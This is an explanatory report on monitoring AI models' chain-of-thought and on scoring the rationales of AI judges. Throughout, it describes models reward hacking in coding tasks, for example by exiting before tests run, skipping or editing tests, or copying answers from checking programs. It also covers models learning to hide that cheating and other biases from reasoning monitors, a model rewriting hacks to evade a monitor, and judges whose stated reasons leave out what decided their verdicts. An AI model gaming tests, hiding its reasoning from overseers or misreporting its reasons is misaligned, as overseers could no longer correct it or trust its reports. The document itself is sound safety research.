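Baker and colleagues also give an example close to a judge's work. A model reads two résumés, decides that Sally is the better candidate, and recommends Tim because it is biased against women. A monitor, here a second model that reads the first one's reasoning, can catch this if the reasoning mentions the bias. If training penalized sexist remarks in the reasoning, the model might leave them out and still recommend Tim, and the monitor could no longer detect the bias.

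This position conflicts with an older view in AI safety. Earlier researchers generally held that supervising a model's steps makes it safer, because a model rewarded only for outcomes can reach right answers through bad reasoning. The research group Ought even called such supervision "safety by construction". Supporters of rationale scores make a similar argument about judges. Baker and colleagues think their experiments complicate the older view.

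### A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI first tried a monitor while training the company's most advanced model at the time, a reasoning model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini. The model had to add features to existing code and was rewarded when the code passed all the unit tests (small programs that check whether code works). GPT-4o, a weaker model, read the stronger model's work and judged whether it had cheated. GPT-4o had a simple prompt and no special training for the job.

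During training, the agent found two ways to cheat that worked in nearly every environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that made the testing software skip tests. A plain text search could find both in hindsight, so the researchers could check how many cases the monitor had caught.

| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Overall |
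|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The monitor with access to the reasoning did not achieve this by raising many more false alarms. About 77% of its alarms matched the text search, against 81% for the monitor without access. Both figures probably understate the monitors' accuracy, because an alarm about cheating that the text search doesn't cover counts as false.

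The agent often stated plainly what it was doing. After several failed attempts at one task, it wrote "Let's hack" and made the program return the error codes that the tests expected. The monitor also found cheats that worked on a single problem, such as recovering a reference solution left in the task's files. The monitor flagged the skipped tests before the researchers noticed. After they repaired the environments, the two common cheats quickly became rare.

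As a monitor, the smaller GPT-4o-mini caught only 12% of the same cases, partly because it often gave no verdict.

### When the monitor's score entered the reward

If an agent's reasoning reveals its cheating so reliably, a developer may be tempted to penalize the reasoning. Baker and colleagues tested this with a less capable agent in the same kind of coding environment. To make cheating easy to count, they made the tests editable but instructed the agent not to edit them. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests as edited but failed at least one after they undid the edits. This measure misses other cheating, such as copying the expected answers into the code, but the researchers found by inspection that editing tests was the easiest way to cheat for the agent to learn. GPT-4o was again the monitor, but this time it read only the reasoning.

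When the reward depended only on the tests, the agent cheated more and more as training went on. It did so openly, and halfway through training the monitor caught almost every case.

In another run, the agent earned the reward only if the tests passed and the monitor flagged nothing. This agent produced more genuine solutions than the other and cheated less, but it still cheated, and the share of its cheating that the monitor caught fell to near zero. Baker and colleagues plot the cheating rates and call the remaining rate "significant", but give no figure. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a summary of the work for a wider audience, reports that penalizing "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour.

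In a typical example from this run, the agent's reasoning reads like an honest programmer's notes on where the fault might be and which functions to check. The agent then changes a test so that it cannot fail.

The penalty worked better early in training than later. Baker and colleagues show this by comparing the penalty with using the same monitor as a filter. They let each agent try a task up to 32 times and kept the first attempt the monitor accepted. Early in training, the penalized agent found more genuine solutions than the unpenalized one and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, cheating rose quickly among the penalized agent's accepted solutions but stayed low among the unpenalized agent's.

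The filter has its own drawback. By the middle of training, the unpenalized agent often used all 32 attempts without producing one the monitor would accept. A developer would at least notice these failures, whereas the penalized agent almost always got past the monitor.

To stop the penalty when it has helped and not yet done harm, at the quarter mark in these results, a developer would need a way to count the cheating. Baker and colleagues could find that point only because they had designed the tasks to allow such a count. Without one, a developer would see an agent that passes its tests and whose reasoning looks clean, both before and after it began to hide its cheating.

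### Why the penalty leaves hidden cheating behind

An agent can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without mentioning it. On a hard task, an honest attempt will usually fail the tests and earn nothing. Cheating openly passes the tests but triggers the monitor, so it also earns nothing, while cheating without mentioning it earns the full reward.

The GRPO formula shows what this does to training. In the invented group below, the agent tries a hard task four times.

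| Attempt | Reward, tests only | Advantage | Reward, tests and monitor | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to cheat in its reasoning and cheats | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.577 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.732 |
| Honest attempt, tests fail | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.577 |
| Honest attempt, tests fail | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.577 |

When the reward depends only on the tests, training reinforces cheating equally whether or not the agent mentions it in its reasoning. Adding the monitor makes open cheating less likely but gives unmentioned cheating a larger advantage than before. The agent does not have to plan any deception for this to happen.

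The same reasoning may explain the early gains. At first, most cheating follows from an explicit plan, so penalising the plan also removes much of the cheating. When the agent can solve the task honestly, doing so earns as much reward as hidden cheating. Hidden cheating becomes common only after the agent has done it often enough for training to reinforce it. Baker and colleagues argue more generally that any monitor that misses some cases leaves some bad behaviour in place, and that reinforcement learning can increase this behaviour if it is easier to learn than the good behaviour.

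### The monitorability tax

Developers who keep reasoning out of the reward give up the early gains from scoring it. Baker and colleagues call this loss a monitorability tax. To keep the reasoning useful to monitors, a company might have to deploy slightly less capable models or pay more to run them. OpenAI's later *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* uses the term for the extra computing power needed to answer with a smaller model that reasons at length instead of a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model can match the larger one and is easier to monitor.

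Developers sometimes have an easy alternative to training a model's reasoning directly. For example, a company may want to show users the reasoning but find that some of it breaks its content rules. Instead of training the model to follow those rules when it reasons, the company can have another model write a summary for users and leave the original reasoning alone. Developers have no such alternative when they score the reasoning because doing so makes the model better.

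Experiments on rationale scores give a rough idea of how much performance a judge would lose if its developer refused to score rationales. The Qwen team's smaller judge gained nine points on JudgeBench from such scoring, but the loss from refusing would probably be smaller.

In 2025, OpenAI strongly recommended that developers of frontier models not apply strong supervision to the chain of thought, even if this meant giving up some performance. It urged "extreme caution" for light supervision as well.

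Korbak and colleagues, writing four months later, are less absolute. Their paper has about forty authors, including Baker and others from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They ask developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results in the system cards for new models, and weigh them when deciding what to train and deploy. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training. But they think a developer could reasonably accept a slight loss of monitorability if scoring the reasoning made the model dramatically better aligned. They find it "plausible, though far from clear" that some forms of supervision could have this effect.

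They take no position on whether companies should show the reasoning to users. Showing it would let users report problems they notice, but would also pressure companies to make the reasoning look safe.

### Developers' rules and their mistakes

OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted the main recommendation, but both have also let graders see reasoning by mistake. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that OpenAI published on 29 September 2026, two months after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Under the guidelines, which cover only reinforcement learning, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach models to evade monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that the company measures monitorability during training and again before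 deployment. OpenAI has also released many of its monitorability tests and added results to the system cards of older models, which is close to what Korbak and colleagues asked for.

Anthropic says in its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that it does not train against any monitor that reads chains of thought or activations, with two exceptions. First, filters with access to the reasoning selected some of the example transcripts used in training. Second, an error let the code that computes rewards see the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, which involved computer use, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some of these episodes, the reasoning reached preference models, which score how good a response looks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the error changed the models' reasoning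 much, but thinks it plausibly had some effect on their ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing it.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, lists two other lapses by the company. An earlier error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to graders in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, near the end of training. Graders had also seen Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because the company had not decided whether to prevent it.

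Redwood Research argues that the 8% error would have been easy to find, because someone who inspected 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably find reasoning in about eight. The same check would probably have missed the smaller error, since the chance of finding even one case was below 1%. A more thorough test is to alter the reasoning in many recorded episodes, keep everything else the same, and check whether the reward changes. Redwood Research estimates that a process for catching most faulty environments would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

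The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI then built a system to scan its past training runs and found that some had exposed the reasoning to graders. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses the company's account. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader with access to the reasoning had scored 1.5% of the trajectories (each the complete record of one attempt at a task).

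OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably slight. Seeing the reasoning made no measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. The company also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, and the model's monitorability score did not change. The reviewer mostly agrees, and estimates that this evidence removes 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused about deploying the models.

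The remaining concern is that these measurements could miss small or narrow effects. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in one of every thousand affected trajectories, and the grader lowered its grade only in those. The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish without noticeably changing the average grade or the monitorability score. The reviewer puts the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%.

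Such small effects are hard to dismiss because the amount of training is so large. The reviewer supposes that the whole run covered ten trillion tokens and that the visible reasoning changed the grade in 1% of the affected trajectories. Training would then put pressure on 0.015 × 0.01 × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion tokens, possibly more than in almost any published experiment on how quickly training damages monitorability.

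### Narrow experiments and poor reasoning

The main experiment of Baker and colleagues used one agent, one type of task and one kind of cheating. They acknowledge that such simple cheating went undetected only because the monitor could not see the agent's actions. More elaborate cheating may need explicit planning, which would be harder to leave out of the reasoning. But they expect this protection to weaken, because more capable models can do more without writing anything down.

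Some later evidence suggests that mild pressure can be harmless. In the work that Redwood Research reviewed, OpenAI also ran several experiments that deliberately put pressure on reasoning. All but one affected more samples than the accident had in any released model, yet the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. The reviewer accepts this for those properties but doubts that it holds for every property. A model might stop making rare admissions after much less training than it takes to change its general tone.

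Anthropic's risk report describes a test that applied stronger pressure without any training. Anthropic took records of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably detected and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to be less detectable. A single rewrite lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but the monitor still flagged every hack often enough for Anthropic to treat it as a severe issue. When the model had up to ten rounds and could read the monitor's reasoning between them, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically harsh because it does not train against the monitor. A developer who did train against it would be giving the model this kind of repeated feedback.

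The harm seems to depend on how much pressure training puts on the reasoning, and nobody has established how much is safe. Korbak and colleagues list this among the open questions. Keeping reasoning out of the reward is a sensible precaution for a company that relies on reading its agents' reasoning, because it may not notice when the reasoning stops being informative. That risk doesn't mean that every reward for reasoning will produce concealment.

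There is also an objection that is especially strong for judges. Keeping the reasoning unscored preserves it as evidence, but that helps little if the reasoning is bad. In the Qwen team's experiments, training a judge only on its verdicts made its reasons match human ones less well than before. A developer who left the reasons unscored would have an accurate record of a judge that prefers answers with emoji, but would still be training a policy on that judge's verdicts.

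One reply is that developers can use a candid record of the judge's reasoning to find what to repair. Baker and colleagues used their monitor this way to fix the environments that allowed cheating. If a judge's reasoning showed a preference for long answers, its developers could add training pairs in which the shorter answer is better, and the reward would still depend only on the verdict. Some pressure would remain, because developers who repair only the faults a monitor finds may gradually favour those it misses, though Baker and colleagues had seen no sign of this. The bigger difficulty is that a judge may have many faults, each needing its own data, while a rationale score can correct several at once.

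Reading the reasoning may also reveal less about judges than about coding agents. Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning, and claims only that a model that doesn't legibly discuss a topic is probably not reasoning about it in many successive steps. A judge can prefer bulleted lists without any such steps. Baker and colleagues found their monitors less effective against simple hacks that rely on formatting or on phrases that fool a reward model, and these are the hacks a judge is most likely to face. For judges, then, keeping reasoning out of the reward may protect weaker evidence than it does for coding agents, and the rationale-scoring experiments suggest that it has a substantial downside.

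Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which developers might supervise part of a model's reasoning and leave the rest unrestricted, so that a monitor could still read reasoning that no grader had scored.

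## The case for scoring the written rationale and leaving the private reasoning alone

A judge that reasons in a scratchpad produces both private reasoning and a written rationale, and its developers can treat the two differently. They can score the rationale, hide the scratchpad from everything that computes the reward, and then read the scratchpad to check whether the rationale is true. Baker and colleagues suggested the same compromise for reasoning models in general. If it works for judges, developers get the better verdicts that scoring rationales seems to bring, and they keep a record of the judge's reasoning that no grader has influenced.

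### How such a judge would work

The judge writes a scratchpad, rationale and verdict, but the training code removes the scratchpad before any grader sees the rest. A separate monitor compares the scratchpad with the rationale and reports any mismatch to the developers, but its reports never affect the reward. This works only for judges that have a scratchpad.

Developers already have ways to grade the written rationale by itself. In *EnGRICH* (2026), a second model, the MetaCritic, scores a judge's critiques during training. The MetaCritic takes its criteria from human critiques and applies them to data that has only preference labels. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains critics to write feedback that another model uses to revise a draft. In one version, a grader reads the request, the draft and the feedback, and averages its scores for six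 qualities, such as whether the feedback is specific and actionable. In another, the grader doesn't see the feedback and only decides whether the revision is better than the draft.

"Faithful" is one of the six qualities, but a grader that sees only these texts can at most check that the feedback is true of the draft. To check whether the fault named in the feedback is the one that led to the critic's verdict, someone has to look at the private reasoning.

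Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, measured how much more a model's private reasoning can reveal than its visible answer. Twelve open-weight reasoning models answered multiple-choice questions that came with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The private reasoning mentioned the hint in 87.8% of these cases, and the visible answer mentioned it in 32.8%. Neither mentioned it in 11.8%, so a monitor that read both would still have missed those cases.

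Young searched for keywords such as "professor", which shows where the model mentioned the hint but not whether it described the hint's influence correctly. Many of the visible answers were also just a letter, without reasons. A judge's rationale is more like the answers in which the model did explain itself. On a question about diabetic patients, DeepSeek-R1 made a medical argument for option B in its private reasoning. In its answer it chose option D, as the hint suggested, and defended it with an explanation about diluted urine that appeared nowhere in the reasoning. A meta-judge might well have accepted that explanation, while a monitor with both texts could see that the model had made it up afterwards.

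Telling a model that its reasoning is private may encourage it to give answers that depart from that reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers told a model that the user couldn't see its thinking, asked it for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a thought that it must avoid mentioning Einstein. In the samples they discuss, the model noted that its thinking was hidden from the user and gave a public answer that departed from that thinking. Scoring only the written rationale can tolerate a judge like this, because a monitor reads the private reasoning. But the approach depends on the judge continuing to reason candidly in private while training pushes it to write rationales that look good.

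### Penalties on the output that changed the reasoning

Marks, Drori and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, tested whether training pressure on a model's output also affects its private reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on text puzzles. In one puzzle, the model learned which objects set off a detector and had to predict whether a new object would. It reasoned privately, then gave its answer with a short explanation. The reward went up for a correct answer and down each time the explanation contained the word "detector". In some runs, the word also disappeared from the private reasoning, which was not penalized.

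The model could pass a second puzzle only by cheating. It received a grid of zeros and ones, had to find the size of the largest connected group of ones, and submitted its answer by running a small checking program. The researchers had added a random number to the accepted answer, so the correct count would fail. To pass, the model had to open the checking program and copy the answer, or alter the program so that it always passed. A grader, GPT-4.1 mini, penalized the model for talking about reading the program, but it received only the model's explanations of its commands, not the commands themselves or the private reasoning.

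Early in training, the model openly noted in its private reasoning the answer stored in the program. Later it wrote that it needed to look at the grid again and count, then submitted the copied answer anyway. It passed 82.6% of the time, compared with 93.8% without the penalty, so the penalty also made it somewhat worse at the task. In a run four times as long it passed 87% of the time, so the drop may shrink with more training.

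When the penalty was for the phrase "ground truth" instead, the phrase almost vanished from the private reasoning, but the model typically wrote "answer" in its place, so a monitor based on meaning rather than exact wording would have lost little information. The runs with a grader are better evidence of obfuscation, because in those runs the model stopped discussing the cheating altogether.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out in reply that the cheating was easy and needed little or no reasoning, and that the model could have learned habits specific to one task. A model as small as Qwen3-4B may also barely distinguish its reasoning from its answer, in which case a penalty on one would affect both.

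The full paper, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, which Drori, Marks and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, covers three tasks and somewhat larger models. Their summary, *Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT*, reports each result as an average of ten runs. They measured the change by applying the output penalty's test to the private reasoning, and did not use that measurement in training.

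| Task | Model | What the penalty on the output targeted | What happened to the private reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit an answer that is available only in the checking program | Qwen3-8B | The word "verifier", or any talk of reading the program | It mentioned reading the program less often, though the model nearly always submitted the right answer |
| Factor the derivative of a polynomial | Qwen-14B | The fully expanded derivative | The expanded derivative disappeared |
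| Answer a question whose accepted answer is random and appears only in a hint | Qwen3-4B | Mention of the hint | It mentioned the hint much less often, though the model still used it |

The polynomial result is weaker than the title suggests. One of the researchers agreed with a reader that it isn't obfuscation, because the penalty targeted writing the expanded derivative and the model actually stopped writing it. The result shows that pressure on the output can greatly change how a model reasons in private. In the task with hints, the model could earn the reward only by using the hint, so when it mentioned the hint less often, its reasoning had become less informative.

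### How the pressure spreads

Both mechanisms that the paper identifies are visible in the formula for the training update. For a judge, call the private reasoning *c*, the output *o* (the rationale and verdict), the verdict reward *V* and the rationale score *S*. Leaving out the comparison with other attempts, one judgment changes the model in the direction

(V + S) × ∇log p(c) + (V + S) × ∇log p(o | c)

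Here ∇log p(c) is the change to the model's weights that makes the reasoning c more likely, and ∇log p(o | c) is the change that makes the output o more likely given that reasoning. The meta-judge computes *S* from the rationale alone, but *S* multiplies both terms.

Parametric spillover is the effect of shared weights that Korbak and colleagues described, and it comes from the second term. Conditional spillover comes from the first term. A model tends to continue as it began. If private reasoning that avoids a topic is more often followed by a rationale that avoids it too, that reasoning earns more reward on average, and training reinforces it directly.

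Four hypothetical judgments of the French Revolution answers illustrate conditional spillover. All four verdicts are correct, so each scores 1 point. A judgment scores another point if its rationale is about answer B's historical errors, but no extra point if its rationale is about length.

| Private reasoning | Rationale | V + S | Advantage (total minus mean) | Advantage from V alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
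| Notes that A is longer | A is longer | 1 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Notes that A is longer | B has historical errors | 2 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Doesn't mention length | B has historical errors | 2 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Doesn't mention length | B has historical errors | 2 | +0.25 | 0 |

The two scratchpads that mention length have an average advantage of −0.25, and the other two average +0.25. Training therefore discourages mentioning length in the scratchpad, even though the meta-judge never saw one. The advantages would be the same whether the two judges that didn't mention length had ignored it or had used it without writing it down.

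### Two ways to keep the texts apart

The remedy for parametric spillover is to use two models. One, the mind, writes the private reasoning, and the other, the face, reads it and writes the output. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, had proposed this design earlier under the name "Shoggoth + Face". The remedy for conditional spillover, called reward targeting, is to remove *S* from the first term, so that only the verdict reward reaches the private reasoning. In the table above, all four scratchpads would then have an advantage of 0. With both remedies the update becomes

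V × ∇log p_mind(c) + (V + S) × ∇log p_face(o | c)

In the research note, using two models without reward targeting only sometimes kept the word "detector" in the private reasoning, and the results varied a lot between runs. The failures are some evidence that conditional spillover is real, since separate weights should have stopped the parametric kind. With both remedies, Drori and colleagues fully restored the reasoning's openness in the checking-program task and kept the reward high. In the polynomial task, they recovered most of the missing derivatives at the same reward.

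Results were worse on the task with hints. Using both remedies kept mentions of the hint about as frequent as in training without a penalty, but the reward fell almost to zero. Either remedy alone also kept the hint visible to a monitor, and reduced the reward less. This task is the closest to a judge's work, because the model has to give an answer and then an acceptable explanation of it.

Running two models takes more compute. In the research note's checking-program task, training a mind and a face of equal size took 30% longer than training one model, though a smaller face might be enough.

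Supporters of rationale scores hope that the score will improve what the judge thinks about before it decides, for example by making it look for factual errors. Full separation prevents this, because the mind reaches the verdict and only the face is trained on the rationale score. The judge may then learn to write better reasons for the same verdicts. Some of the spillover that makes the scratchpad weaker evidence may also be what makes the rationale score useful. Developers would have to find out how much of the gain in accuracy remains when they separate the two texts.

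### Obfuscation on tasks outside the training data

A developer might expect spillover to affect only the topics that the grader penalizes. Mitrani and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks*, found that it can reach further. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions that contained information the models had instructions to ignore. Using that information earned the reward. There were four datasets:

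- general-knowledge questions with leaked grader scores that pointed to wrong answers
- factual questions from a user who had already stated a belief, where agreeing paid
- pairs of functions, where a faulty one passed a leaked and too narrow set of tests
- moral choices in which the corrupt option benefited the user

Each run trained a model on three of the datasets and 800 ordinary questions, and held back the fourth dataset for testing. A fifth dataset, in which users state dangerous medical beliefs, was used only for testing. An overseer model penalized any admission that the leaked information had influenced the answer. In some runs the penalty applied to the trained model's private reasoning, and in others to a summary it wrote afterwards for the user.

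When the penalty applied to the reasoning, the models used the leaked information almost every time on the training tasks, and a monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. The same happened on the held-out dataset and on the medical questions, where nobody had trained the models to hide anything.

Penalizing only the summary had a similar effect. The models exploited the leaked information on both kinds of unseen task, and the monitor again found little sign of this in their private reasoning. In one medical case, the user believed in treating a burn with essential oils. The model expressed confusion about basic first aid in its private reasoning, then chose the essential oils. In other cases, the model rambled about the wording of the question, or its reasoning looked like normal work on the problem but still led to the rewarded answer.

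In these experiments, the summary written after private reasoning most closely resembles a judge's scored rationale, so this result counts against the compromise. But the graphs that Mitrani and colleagues published for the unseen tasks show the clearest of four training runs, which is enough to tell that the effect can occur but not how often. The habit also transferred less strongly when the leaked information appeared in ordinary sentences without the formatting used in training. In one such test, with the larger model and a penalty on the reasoning, the habit appeared for two of the four held-back datasets and not for the user-belief questions. The reward also depended on the length of the private reasoning, though not on its content.

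Judging also differs from these tasks, where the models could earn the reward and avoid the penalty only by hiding their use of forbidden information. A judge can usually earn both its rewards honestly, by finding the real fault in the worse answer and naming it. Spillover is more worrying on pairs where the judge can't find that fault, or where the labels follow a bias such as a preference for length. On such pairs, a judge scores best by following the bias and writing about something else in its rationale.

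### Reasoning that no longer does any work

Private reasoning can lose its value even without any penalty. Training reinforces whatever accompanies a correct answer, so a passage can persist long after it no longer helps produce the answer. Some researchers call this vestigial reasoning, by analogy with organs that have lost their function.

Suppose a model approves or rejects loan applications, and its training reward is secretly higher for approving Canadians. The model approves some Canadians by chance, after reasoning about their savings or jobs, and training reinforces that reasoning along with the approvals. Over time the model may learn to base its decisions on nationality while still writing about savings and jobs. When researchers stopped a model trained in this kind of setting from writing out its reasoning, most of its decisions stayed the same.

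The reasoning can also become misleading when the model has no incentive to hide anything. If the secret rule rewards approving applicants who lose money, a model that writes about income will tend to reach the wrong decision, because it will treat a high income as a good sign. Reasoning that avoids income does better on average, so training favours it, and the model ends up using income without discussing it.

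*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) found something similar in judges. The judge compared pairs of answers that people had liked equally, one from Google's Gemini and one from Anthropic's Claude, each labelled with its source. It was told to be fair and divided one point between the two answers. The reward was highest when it gave Gemini 0.9, whatever the answers said. No grader read the judge's reasoning. After training, three models favoured Gemini in 93% to 100% of pairs.

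A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, then read the judges' reasoning and tried to detect when they were departing from the instruction to be fair. It scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The judges rarely discussed which company's model had written an answer, but their reasoning often contained the scores they were about to give, so a monitor could predict the verdict without learning the reason for it. Monitoring worked better in Yan and Hewitt's tests on length limits and coding, where the reasoning sometimes included preparation that favoring a brand doesn't require, such as a long list of topics or a draft of the faulty program.

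This doesn't count against scoring rationales in particular, because the reward here depended only on the verdict. But a developer could follow the compromise with no leak and still have a scratchpad that reveals nothing about a simple bias.

### What a leaky separation still offers

Hiding the scratchpad from graders removes the most direct pressure on it, but the indirect pressure that remains matters more than one might expect. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that spillover from training on outputs has affected the monitorability of OpenAI's models more than the company's accidental grading of their reasoning did. Redwood's reviewer warns against focusing so much on keeping graders away from the reasoning that people forget the other causes. Drori and colleagues go further and conclude that training only on outputs is not a viable way to avoid obfuscation.

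They also say their results fit earlier findings that models struggle to hide reasoning they need. Their models left out steps they didn't need, or claimed to have used a method they hadn't. The compromise therefore probably protects evidence about difficult checks, such as a comparison of two long proofs, much better than evidence about preferences for length, position or brand.

Young's results suggest that after ordinary training, a model's private reasoning shows a good deal about what influenced its answer. Companies had already trained those twelve models to give answers that people would like, and most of their reasoning still mentioned the hints. But the models differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned a hint in its visible answers, while Qwen3.5-27B usually mentioned it in both its answers and its private reasoning, so a developer can't assume that a new judge will resemble either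 of them.

A mismatch between the scratchpad and the rationale remains useful evidence even if scoring the rationale also affects the scratchpad. If the judge dwells on length in its scratchpad but cites historical errors in its rationale, the developer has good reason to distrust that judgment, because training gave the judge no incentive to invent the remark about length. Agreement between the two texts is much weaker evidence, since the judge may have reported its reasons honestly or may now be leaving the same thing out of both.

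To tell these apart, a developer could train a second judge on the same pairs, rewarding only its verdicts, and then give both judges test pairs in which the worse answer is longer. If both choose the longer answer equally often but only the second mentions length in its private reasoning, scoring the first judge's rationales has probably affected its private reasoning too. This test works only for biases the developer already knows to look for.

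## Do judges' rationales state what decided the verdict?

The case against scoring judges' rationales depends largely on how accurately the rationales state what decided the verdicts before anyone scores them. If they already misreport the reasons, scoring can't make them much less accurate. But scoring could still do harm, because a more convincing account of the wrong reasons would be harder to detect.

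To test whether a rationale states what decided the verdict, researchers change something that shouldn't matter, then check whether the verdict changes and whether the rationale mentions the change. Comparing the rationale with an annotator's reasons doesn't test this, because a judge can accurately report a reason that no annotator would share.

### Swapping the labels

In the usual version of the test, a researcher takes two answers to a question and attaches an irrelevant label to each, such as a date of 2025 for the first and 1950 for the second. The judge chooses an answer and gives a short reason. The researcher then swaps the labels, keeps the answers in the same order, and asks again. The researcher also sets the judge to always pick the most likely next word, so that the verdict doesn't vary by chance. If the verdict changes, the labels caused the change.

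The test produces two rates:

verdict shift rate = pairs whose verdict changes ÷ all pairs

cue acknowledgment rate = rationales that mention the label ÷ all rationales

Here is an invented example with five pairs of answers, A and B.

| Pair | Verdict when A is "new" | Verdict when A is "old" | Rationales that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 0 of 2 |
| 2 | A | B | 0 of 2 |
| 3 | A | B | 1 of 2 |
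| 4 | B | B | 0 of 2 |
| 5 | B | A | 0 of 2 |

Three of the five verdicts change, so the verdict shift rate is 60%. One of the ten rationales mentions the date, so the acknowledgment rate is 10%. The rationales for pairs 1 and 4 are not at fault for leaving out the date, because the judge would have reached the same verdict either way. In pair 2, the date decided at least one of the two verdicts, but neither rationale mentions it.

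This gives a rough minimum for how often a faithful judge should acknowledge the labels. Without labels, the judge would have chosen one of the two answers, so in every pair that changes, a label overturned that choice at least once. At least one of the pair's two rationales should mention that label, so the acknowledgment rate should be at least half the shift rate, or 30% here.

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and 100 pairs of short stories. Some labels gave a date, and others attributed the text to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source.

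GPT-4o chose the first factual answer in 72 of 100 pairs when its label was "new" and in 42 when its label was "old". The paper reports this net change as a shift of 30%, although it defines the rate as the share of verdicts that change. In the invented example, the net figure would be only 20%, because the judge chose A three times under one labelling and twice under the other. The change in pair 5 cancelled out one of the other changes. Given GPT-4o's totals, anywhere from 30 to 86 verdicts could have changed.

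Gemini's net shift on the same questions was 16 points. Both judges also preferred texts attributed to humans over those attributed to language models, and Gemini's preference reached 22 points on the stories. GPT-4o preferred the label "expert" to "unknown" by 18 points on the factual questions. Some of the other shifts, such as Gemini's 4-point preference for newer stories, are small enough to be chance with only 100 pairs.

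The published results cover 34 runs of 100 judgments, or about 3,400 rationales. None mentioned a label, and all explained the verdict by qualities such as clarity or completeness.

### Judges that sometimes mention the label

A larger study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), found exceptions. It tested six judges on the same two kinds of text, again with 100 pairs of each. The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-235B and Llama3-70B. Besides source and date, the labels gave the supposed author's age, gender, ethnicity or level of education. The table shows some of the more revealing results, with shifts again given as net figures.

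| Label | Judge | Texts | Net shift | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 71 points | 0% |
| Date | Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | 32 points | 57% |
| Date | Qwen3-235B | Stories | 29 points | 5% |
| Education | Qwen3-235B | Stories | 74 points | 13% |
| Human or language model | Gemma-3-27B | Stories | 45 points | 1.5% |
| Ethnicity | Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | −3 points | 46% |

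Qwen comfortably passes the rough minimum when it judges factual answers by date, but fails when it judges stories by date or education. A developer who audited it only on factual questions would therefore trust its rationales too much. Across all judges and labels, the average shift was larger on stories than on factual questions (about 23 points versus 18), and the average acknowledgment rate was lower (2% versus 10%).

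The ethnicity result shows that mentioning a label is different from being influenced by it. Qwen mentioned the supposed author's ethnicity in almost half of its rationales for factual answers, but its verdicts barely changed overall. Qwen may have credited the label with an influence the label didn't have, or changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out. Gender labels had little effect on any judge, and no rationale mentioned them.

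The prompts in both studies may have encouraged the judges to leave out what decided their verdicts. They asked for a brief explanation and, for the factual questions, told the judge to consider correctness and clarity, so a judge that answered in those terms was following instructions. The judges are also older general-purpose models that neither study trained to evaluate. Neither study trained them to satisfy a monitor either, so judges can leave out the basis of a verdict without such training.

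### Labels on equivalent summaries

When one answer is only slightly better than the other, a label may change the verdict even if the judge's stated reasons influence it more. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, reduced this problem by making the two texts nearly equivalent. They had a language model write two paraphrases of the same summary, then told the judge that one came from a language model and the other from a traditional text-extraction program. Two people compared 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

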